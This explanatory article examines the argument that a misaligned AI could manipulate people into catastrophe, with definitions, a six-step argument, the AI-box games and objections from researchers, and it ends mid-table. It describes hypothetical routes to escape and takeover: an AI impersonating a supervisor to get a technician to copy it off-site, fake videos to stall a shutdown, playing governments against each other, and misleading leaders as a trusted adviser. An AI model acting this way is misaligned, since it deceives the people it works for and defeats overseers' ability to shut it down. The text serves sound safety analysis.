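# Would advanced AI manipulate people into catastrophe? The argument, the objections and the evidence

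## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates people when it influences what they believe or do by getting around their reasoning. Companies, regulators and philosophers study AI manipulation mostly because of fraud, propaganda and chatbots that make their users dependent. It is also central to one account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

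According to that account, a powerful AI with aims of its own would be unable to do some things by itself, such as leave the computers it runs on, get weapons or stop people from switching it off. It would persuade or trick people into helping, and many of them would never learn that they had worked for an AI.

In one hypothetical case, an AI tricks a technician into copying it to outside machines. She is on the night shift at a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI models. The AI sends her a work order to copy some files to a customer's machines and open a connection that the firewall normally blocks. When she rings the number on the order, the AI imitates her supervisor's voice and tells her that the customer is losing money by the minute. The AI has invented the customer, and the files are a copy of the AI itself, but she follows the order and goes home thinking she has helped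 someone.

Parts of this are now ordinary crime. Criminals use cloned voices to trick system administrators into sharing login details, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. People disagree about whether an AI would ever run such a scheme on its own initiative, and whether it could cause a catastrophe by doing so.

Critics object that the story relies on AI having the motives of a rival creature, and they see little reason to expect that it would. They think serious harm is more likely to come from people misusing AI, ordinary mistakes, commercial incentives or gradual dependence on AI.

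Two prominent figures on this side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, in an essay excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They object that utopians and doomsayers alike "treat it akin to a separate species". In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan added that ordinary market and regulatory measures can handle safety without extraordinary steps such as a pause. On the opposite side, Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts superhuman manipulation among the main things an AI would need on the most likely early routes to a takeover.

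*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which can look like a tautology to the people who hold it. That is a fair description of much of the debate. The two sides often mean different things by the same words, so it helps to define the terms first.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

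Persuasion is any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Researchers at Google DeepMind nest the terms in this way. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) proposed the scheme in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) based experiments on it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In the 2026 version, a manipulator influences decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, the honest counterpart, succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own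 scrutiny.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate rational persuasion and coercion with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer and commissions will rise, she is using rational persuasion. Offering overtime pay is also rational persuasion, since the staff can weigh the offer and say no. Threatening to fire them is coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one, and its victims know what is happening to them.

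The same example can illustrate the other terms. The manager manipulates a salesman if she tells him that his colleagues will be covering for him while he sits at home, so that guilt will make him stay. She deceives him if she tells him an invented rumour that head office plans to dismiss everyone who leaves at six. Social engineering means tricking or pressuring a person into giving access or approval that security rules would refuse. The manager falls for it if a stranger rings her, claims to be from the computer department and gets her to read out her password. The technician at the data centre also fell for it.

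Under these definitions, a chatbot's blackmail threat is coercion, even though it is only text. If the threat is a bluff, it is also deception. An AI that openly hired someone at a fair wage would be persuading them.

Real conversations rarely involve only one kind of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. They also note that honest persuasion can cause harm, as when someone persuades you to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows the child is allergic to it.

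Akbulut and colleagues measure manipulation by counting eight cues in a model's writing: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The supervisor's voice on the telephone used the last of these cues.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and the definition a study uses affects what it counts. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. On their view, friends who know you should not drink and wave martinis in front of you are tempting you rather than manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Friends who secretly arrange for you to come across articles on alcohol and weight gain are manipulating you, even though you end up making the better choice.

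In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle objects that most people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though these tactics are hard to miss. He proposes that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, or giving in against one's own better judgement. He concedes that the second part of this proposal, which is meant to cover pressure, may not convince everyone.

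So an AI that openly guilt-trips a user has manipulated them by Noggle's standard and DeepMind's, but not by Susser's. The choice of definition hardly affects the catastrophe argument, since the firewall opens either way, but it greatly affects any figure on how often models manipulate.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It may end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent. Others say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a careless designer.

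El-Sayed and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by asking how an output is likely to affect a person's decision-making. The word "deliberately" in the 2026 definition brings the problem back, although the experiments measure only cues and effects. Judging by behaviour seems to be the only workable approach for now, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines deceptive capability by outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Distinguishing deception from error still requires some evidence of purpose, such as written reasoning in which the model works out that a false statement would help it.

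Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" much more broadly in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, to cover a loose family of ways to get people to do what you want. These include mass persuasion, relationship-building, hijacking attention and even discovering new ideologies or religions. They also include changing what people think others believe. If every general in an army comes to believe that the other generals back a coup, each has a reason to join, so the belief is self-fulfilling even if no general's private opinion of the government changes. Linch excludes crude force, such as a robot with a gun, and crude payment.

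Much of this also counts as manipulation under the DeepMind definition. But we can learn very little about the generals from an experiment in which one person chats with one model for ten minutes, and a reader who sees the claim "AI is already more persuasive than people" should ask which of these things the speaker measured.

### Can it, would it, and would that be enough?

People on both sides tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether AI can manipulate people into taking important actions. This is a question about capability, meaning what a model can do when someone directs it to. The answer may depend on how long the contact lasts, and an AI companion can spend a lot of time with a person. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, gives an evolutionary reason to think that people resist changing their important actions after brief dealings with strangers they do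 not trust. It also suggests that friends and partners have far more influence, and that the main limit on this influence is time spent with the person.

The second question is whether AI would manipulate people. That depends on its propensity, which is how often a model does something without being told to. A locksmith could burgle your house, but you let him in because you think his propensity to do so is low.

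Studies do not always measure exactly the propensity that the catastrophe argument depends on. In one condition of the DeepMind experiments, researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, but left the method open. Guilt trips in the second condition are some evidence of how a model pursues a goal it was given, but they reveal little about whether it would adopt a hidden goal that nobody gave it.

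The third question is whether manipulation would be enough to cause a catastrophe, since even a capable and willing AI might fail. Someone has to be in a position to do the damage, and other people and safeguards have to fail to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the setting as a condition separate from capability and propensity. The setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI has access to and what it has permission to do. A customer-service bot and an AI with full access to a cloud-computing account may use the same model. The full argument from a misaligned AI to a catastrophe has six steps, and answering yes to any one of these questions still leaves some of those steps open.

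Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, which occurs whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. Your friends with the articles on alcohol caused you process harm but no outcome harm. The researchers use the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They found that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict these changes, so a chatbot that often uses guilt trips may persuade nobody.

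A catastrophe is defined only by its outcome, which is either deaths on a scale comparable to a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Emptied bank accounts and a rigged election are serious harms, but they count as catastrophes only if they lead to one of those outcomes. Linch would also include a future made worse because AI persuaded people of falsehoods or fixed them in values they would have dropped on reflection. That may count as a catastrophe, but it is very hard to say what evidence would bear on it.

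### How a model comes to act, and whether it has goals

The AI in question is usually a large language model, a program that produces text. It is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text.

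A second stage of training makes the model useful to people. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question or attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some scores are based on people's preferences. For mathematics and computer code, they can be based on an automatic check of the result.

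An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser, email or code. The software around the model gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and lets it continue. An agent with an email account could send a false work order itself, while a model confined to a chat window could only ask its user to send one.

Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI, rather than writing a goal into its weights, and they find out only afterwards whether they got what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. The systems got better at convincing the raters that an answer was right, but they did not give right answers more often. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its behaviour serves aims that its developers and users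 did not intend.

Whether such a system has goals is harder to judge. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions because of the outcomes one expects them to bring about. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This behaviour fits equally well with the agent having learned the wrong goal or having learned no goal, only a habit of going there. A better test would be to block the usual path, because a system pursuing an outcome should look for another route.

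The two readings predict different things about manipulation. A model with only a habit of flattering whoever scores it might never go beyond flattery, while a model with a goal of getting high scores could pursue that goal with new people and with methods that never came up in training. Agents clearly work towards goals that users type in. The dispute is over whether training also gives a model more lasting goals, which it would carry from task to task and protect from its own developers.

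The February edition of the safety review listed projects lasting several days among the things AI could not do alone. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers run them in large teams. Linch places the persuasive ability of mid-2026 models between that of professionals and the best humans in laboratory conversations, and between that of average people and professionals in everyday settings. Linch also now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research.

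## The theoretical argument that a misaligned AI would manipulate people

The argument that a misaligned AI would manipulate people into a catastrophe has six steps:

1. An AI has aims that conflict with ours.
2. It plans towards those aims over long periods.
3. It needs people's help or consent to achieve them.
4. Manipulating people works better for it than dealing with them honestly, hacking computers or waiting.
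5. It is good enough at manipulation to succeed.
6. Safeguards fail, and what people then do is enough to cause a catastrophe.

If any step is false, the argument fails, although AI might still cause a catastrophe in another way. Dung's broader argument in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* has a similar form, with four premises and the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

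### Conflicting aims and long plans

Step 1 could come about because developers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. Holden Karnofsky explains how in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose someone rates an AI's answers to 100 questions and is mistaken about five of the questions. An AI that always tells the truth gets 95 good marks, while one that works out what the rater believes and says that gets 100. Training therefore favours telling raters what they believe, though nobody meant to reward deception.

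Automatic scores can reward the wrong behavior too. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that developers rewarded for collecting points in a boat-racing game. The program steered in circles picking up points and never won the race.

A boat going in circles is harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a far more capable AI could have an equally odd aim, and that people would be in its way. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare our position to that of orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but we still destroy their forests because we want the land.

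The best reason to expect step 2, long-term planning, is that customers will pay for it. Plans keep going wrong in a long project, so whoever does the work must get round obstacles and keep trying. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long projects in the real world would be similarly persistent, and would treat a person about to switch it off as one more obstacle, even if it did not fear death or resent its owners.

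This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. An instrumental goal, such as money, access or staying switched on, is something an AI seeks because it helps with another goal. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or rent more computers. There are exceptions, such as an AI with the goal of doing nothing, which would have no use for money.

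The AI that tricked the technician at the data centre could have been a theorem-prover. Suppose it proves ten theorems a day and its developers plan to switch it off in ten days. If it behaves, it will prove 100 more. If it sends the false work order and the trick succeeds, a copy will run elsewhere for 1,000 days and prove 10,000. If the trick fails, the developers will switch it off at once and it will prove none. The trick therefore yields more theorems on average whenever its chance of success is above 1%, since 1% of 10,000 is 100.

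If the AI instead cares only about theorems proved in the next ten days, it would gain nothing by escaping and would still lose everything if caught, so it should never try. The argument therefore works only if the AI has an odd aim and also cares about the distant future. Many critics doubt that training produces aims of this kind.

### Why it would need people, and why it would manipulate them

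The case for step 3 is that people control most of what an AI on a server might want, from laboratories to the decision whether to retrain it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that an AI could convince people to act for it before it could act in the world by itself.

An AI may need people only for a while. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that Anthropic's model Mythos had the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026. An AI that can break into a computer has less need to ask someone for the password. Better robots would further reduce its need for people.

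Step 4 is the claim that manipulation works better than the alternatives. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI assistant to buy "a great TV for a great price". The assistant can send emails and make phone calls, and lying to a seller might get a better price. Deception is then one more possible move, as in chess, and involves no malice. He expects companies to notice and stop crude lies like this, but he fears that they will stop only the lies they notice, and so train the AI to deceive people more carefully.

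A misaligned AI also has a reason to be dishonest. If it told its developers that it wanted something they did not want, they would retrain it or shut it down. Similarly, the technician would not have opened the firewall for an AI that said it was trying to escape.

But honesty may work better than this suggests. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that people are easiest to persuade when what you want them to do is in their interests, because you can show them the evidence. He expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to be superhumanly good at finding deals that benefit both sides. If he is right, an AI could get a great deal of help by paying fairly and telling the truth about nearly everything. It might have to lie only about what the work was for. This makes step 4 less likely if that step requires constant trickery, but a single lie about the purpose could still be enough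 to lead people into catastrophe.

A misaligned AI could also wait. If it expects people to trust it more next year, it has a reason to behave well until then. But its developers may replace it first, and its successor may have different aims.

The main evidence for step 5 is that AI already persuades people better than skilled humans do in some settings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters in conversation. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes gave a theoretical reason to expect more progress, which is that developers can easily collect data to train a persuader by asking people what they think straight after a chat. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. What people say after a chat is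 a poor guide to what they will do months later, and MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, had little success.

The best reason to believe the first half of step 6 is that an AI can try many times. If each attempt to trick someone has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that nobody reports the failures. In a well-run organisation, the first suspicious phone call would put everyone else on guard, making later attempts much less likely to work.

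Tricking someone into opening a firewall would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bales and colleagues mention several things that could help an escaped copy go further. AIs are easy to copy, so there could soon be a great many of them, and people may hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

### The AI-box games

The idea that an AI would talk its way to freedom became well known through a role-playing game. People used to suggest keeping a dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. In 2002, Yudkowsky bet two people who thought this would work that he could play the AI and persuade them to let him out, and both did. They had agreed to talk by text for at least two hours, and he would have paid them $10 in one game and $20 in the other if they had kept him in.

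He later played three more games, with stakes of thousands of dollars. According to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he won one, lost two and then gave up, partly because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. He has never revealed what he said, because he didn't want people to read the conversation and decide that they would have resisted.

Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, a player who won twice recommends a prepared script. The post also warns gatekeepers never to play against a friend, who will know which arguments to use and will win their sympathy more easily.

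The games do show that feeling certain you would refuse is weak evidence that you would. The first two gatekeepers were sure that nobody could talk them into letting the AI out, but a human playing the AI persuaded them both.

Yudkowsky's five AI-box games provide very little evidence of how often an AI would succeed, and he himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the games were a fair sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't fair, because he chose his opponents. The gatekeepers also weren't guarding anything, so one who gave in would lose a bet at worst.

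The rules also differ from real life, some in ways that help the AI and others in ways that hurt it. Among those that help, one gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI, must keep talking and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI's player can announce that a week has passed. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say that the AI has provided one. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI's player lost, said he would tell a real AI that he wanted to sleep on it and ask some other smart people, which is sensible but against the rules of the game.

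Other rules make it harder for the AI to win. It cannot offer real bribes, and the gatekeeper must knowingly let it go, so trickery does not count. A real AI would have more than one evening and could try to persuade more than one person. Yudkowsky notes in the rules that a real AI might get out by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone". The technician at the data centre never agreed to release an AI, so her AI would have lost under these rules.

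### From one gatekeeper to a whole society

Hardly anyone now keeps AI in a box. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the idea quaint because companies connect their AIs to the internet and give them email access as fast as they can. Writers have since proposed several other ways for an AI to use people.

A misaligned AI could hire or trick helpers who do not know what they are helping with. Yudkowsky (2006) described such a helper in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. That person unknowingly builds the first stage of a molecular machine.

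The supplement to the 2025 book gives a version of the argument in which the AI doesn't need to trick anyone. The AI is allowed to talk only to a woman named Alice, whose employers hope it will give her miraculous new technology. To build the technology, Alice has to follow many instructions she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her. Her employers could keep her safe by ignoring everything the AI suggests, but then they would have no reason to run it.

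Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a real example of people giving an AI resources. Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, requested money to hire a server. By the time of their book, it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. Since it made the request openly, this is evidence that an AI can raise money from strangers, but not that it can deceive them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The others were improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, describes how a takeover might go. The AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, which is when manipulation matters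 most, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

Bostrom's standard for a superpower was very high, since it had to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence alone would bring so much power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant's, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

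An AI weaker than Bostrom's could still exploit existing divisions. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described how in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals".

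Unlike the technician, allies would know that they were working with an AI. They might believe in its cause or expect a reward. An AI could also set its opponents against each other, which would not require their loyalty. Christiano worries about a future in which the United States thinks developing AI any further is unsafe, but a rival country already has the technology. An AI that wanted both countries to continue could tell each, perhaps truthfully, that the other had not stopped.

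He also described how an AI could confuse the public while a government was trying to shut it down. Ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the AI, a government abusing its power or a technology company was causing the trouble. Suppose that ministers order several data centres to cut their power, and many convincing fake videos then appear in which the ministers plan to seize the machines for themselves. Even if most viewers don't believe the videos, the AI gains time if enough engineers and judges hesitate for a few days. Making people unsure is much easier than making them believe something in particular, so this route needs only a weaker version of step 5.

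Finally, a misaligned AI could give misleading advice to people in power. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI would influence leaders as a trusted adviser rather than as a salesman. Leaders will have strong incentives to trust an AI whose advice is usually excellent, and the few occasions when it is slightly off will be hard to notice.

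AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) quotes an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, with no grown-up he trusts to help him. The honest candidates and the crooks all interview well, and he doesn't know enough to tell them apart. AI Impacts also gives the main objection, that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and it has not generally disempowered them. A navigation app chooses the route, for example, but the driver still decides where to go. The objection is weaker for an AI adviser that helps people choose their goals.

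### Whether superhuman persuasion would come first

The argument matters most if AI becomes very good at manipulation before it becomes very good at everything else, because an AI that could outplan every government and run its own factories would not need to fool many people.

In a December 2026 essay, Linch argues that persuasion would be central to early AI takeovers and that AI is reasonably likely to become much more persuasive than the best humans soon. Linch thinks many people in AI safety wrongly treat persuasion as just one concern among many, and that people should do much more to guard against it.

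Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not hypnosis or a magic sentence that nobody can resist. This is a much weaker ability than the one Bostrom describes, and a more believable one, because we know what exceptional politicians can do. But it also makes step 6 harder to satisfy, since exceptional politicians often lose.

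Linch wrote most of the essay before the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a note added afterwards, Linch gave somewhat lower odds that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated AI research. Linch still stands by much of the analysis, but leans towards thinking that pausing AI is a greater priority.

This change weakens steps 3 and 4. If AI research becomes fully automated first, AIs may soon improve at hacking, robotics and planning as well, and a misaligned AI would have more ways to get what it wanted without people. It might still manipulate its developers during the research, because they would decide how much to trust its results.

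Barnes had considered the same question of timing. One of Barnes's tests for "highly competent" persuasion was whether an AI could win over a person who knew that it might be lying. To pass, the AI would need an even chance of becoming the person's most trusted source for the next few days, after the person had talked to it for as long as they liked. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance that an AI companion with the influence of a charismatic partner would be possible that early. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

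Barnes wrote that once AI can plan that well, manipulation is just one tool it might use to gain power. Barnes guessed that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes that misaligned AI might cause, and that almost all of them would involve some deception.

### Multiplying the six steps

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its six steps. If each step has a probability of 50%, the result is 1.6%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. Someone can therefore find every step fairly likely and still think the conclusion unlikely, but a small increase in confidence at each step makes the conclusion much more likely.

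The probabilities have to be conditional, so we judge each step assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose that AI turns out to be a strong long-term planner in 50 of 100 possible futures, and a strong manipulator in 50. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25 futures with both. But both abilities may come from the same general intelligence, in which case they could occur in the same 50 futures. For step 5, we therefore need to estimate how likely an AI is to be good at manipulation given that it plans well, needs people and has judged manipulation to be its best option. An AI like that probably has some reason to expect success.

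One step can also make a later step less likely. The better an AI is at planning, the more likely it is to find a way to do without people, so a high probability for step 2 may reduce the probability of step 3.

The total probability is higher if the AI has several routes. Steps 1 and 2 are the same for every route, but an AI that fails to persuade a gatekeeper could still succeed by hiring helpers. The table compares a single route with six independent ones: gatekeepers, unwitting helpers, allies, divided opponents, a confused public and misleading advice. It assumes that steps 3 to 6 have the same probability on every route.

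| Probability of each step | One route | Six independent routes | Upper limit set by steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 61% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 81% | 81% |

Six routes would not be independent, because an AI too clumsy to fool a gatekeeper would probably also fail to fool the public, and a good monitoring system might catch it on every route. With the same probabilities for each step, a realistic total probability would lie between the figure for one route and the figure for six independent routes. The total can never exceed the probability that an AI has conflicting aims and makes long-term plans to achieve them, however many routes there are.

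All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probability of any step. The total also depends on how finely we divide the argument. If we merged the six steps into three and still gave each step a probability of 0.5, the total would rise from 1.6% to 12.5%. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to show that a catastrophe is plausible, rather than very probable. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, but his figure is not limited to catastrophes that involve manipulation.

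Multiplying the probabilities still helps show where a disagreement matters. If five of the steps each have a probability of 0.9 and the sixth has only 0.1, the total for one route is about 6%. A critic can therefore concentrate on the weakest step. Doubts about steps 1 and 2 matter most, because adding more routes cannot make up for them.

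## Theoretical objections to this account of AI motives

The whole argument can be no more probable than step 1 or step 2, so critics have focused mostly on those steps. They doubt that training would give an AI aims that conflict with ours, or that an AI would pursue any aim as relentlessly as the argument requires. Both sides talk about what an AI "wants", which here means only what its behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not it has feelings.

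### Capable systems that are not single-minded

The argument assumes an AI that looks for any effective way to achieve its goals, including ways that nobody trained it to use. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI has to be like this. She imagines a system built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough good reflexes, it could keep a house tidy. But it would not search for new ways to make the house tidier, so it would never think of persuading the owners to send their children to boarding school.

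Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and suspects that many customers would prefer them. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who look for unforeseen ways to help the company. An AI of this kind working for Walmart would have learned to behave like a human manager, so it would plan and forecast but would not invent a technology for controlling shoppers' brains.

Part of this is now out of date. One of the futures Grace described was an economy where demand was mostly for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents for long tasks, which simple input-output systems handle poorly, so MIRI's argument that persistence helps with long projects looks right, at least until the task is over. But an agent may be very resourceful in repairing a program and have no aim left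 once the repair is done. A long-planned catastrophe needs aims that last, and success at long tasks is only weak evidence that an agent has them.

Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous. People's values differ, she argues, and most people could live with a future shaped by someone else's, so a range of values would be acceptable in an AI. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because an AI that lacked one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. If AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it may act on them better than people do.

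The comparison works well for what an AI knows, but a con artist can know what his victims value without sharing their values. The same problem affects a test in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026). He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad reasonably concludes that advanced AI would not need to be given its goals as crude instructions. But a model with terrible aims would give the same answer if it understood what he hoped to hear.

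Grace accepts an exception for an AI that understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' values, since it could have almost any values. Her objection makes small accidental errors look much less frightening, but it gives no reassurance about an AI that is pretending.

### Power is useful, but is it worth pursuing?

Thorstad thinks people move too quickly from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, to two much stronger claims: that most intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

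Gallow makes a similar point about trade-offs in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. To predict whether an agent will pursue something useful, we have to know what it would give up, how likely it is to fail and what else it could be doing.

Gallow then asked what an AI would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagined picking them at random and assumed that the AI chooses rationally. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With more options, or a series of choices, he found mild biases towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. The AI's survival might even leave more to chance, since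 a new and disruptive AI makes the future harder to predict.

Even the claim that an AI would be biased towards keeping its desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent which drops a goal has not failed to serve any goal it still has. That is true once the goal is gone, but before then, a theorem-proving AI that expects its developers to retrain it still wants theorems to be proved and can foresee that fewer will be.

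Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or go through a door and settle in any one of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to the four states at random, the highest will be behind the door three times out of four, so most assignments favour staying on.

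Thorstad responds by imagining an off switch that sends the agent to a place he calls Dreamland, where it can wander for ever among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room behind the door still has three, the highest reward will be in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. Perhaps most AIs would then choose Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy fix. More plausibly, a sensible AI would see that the 97 states are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to whether an AI would let people switch it off.

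The best defence of instrumental convergence is more modest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and how reliably. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to reach it. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and he also proves that no ranking by power can predict all of them. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes will want the ability to bring those about.

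Near-absolute power is the exception. Tarsney expects most goals to make it tempting, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can bring about whatever it wants. His result should worry us most if one AI has a good chance of controlling everything. It is much less informative about a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people have rivals.

### A worked example: the milk van

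Gallow mentions an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or large stores of resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Extending his example shows when power is worth pursuing.

Suppose that an AI drives one of a dairy's 50 vans. It can start its round, or it can first trick the dispatcher into giving it control of the whole fleet. If the trick fails, the dairy switches it off and it delivers nothing. Let *N* be what the AI expects to achieve with its own van, *F* what it would achieve with the fleet, and *s* the chance that the trick works. Some AIs may also dislike deceiving people, and *C* is how much the deception costs such an AI by its own lights, whether or not the trick works. The trick is worth trying only if

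*s* × *F* − *C* > *N*.

| What the AI wants | With its own van (*N*) | With the fleet (*F*) | Cost of deceiving (*C*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
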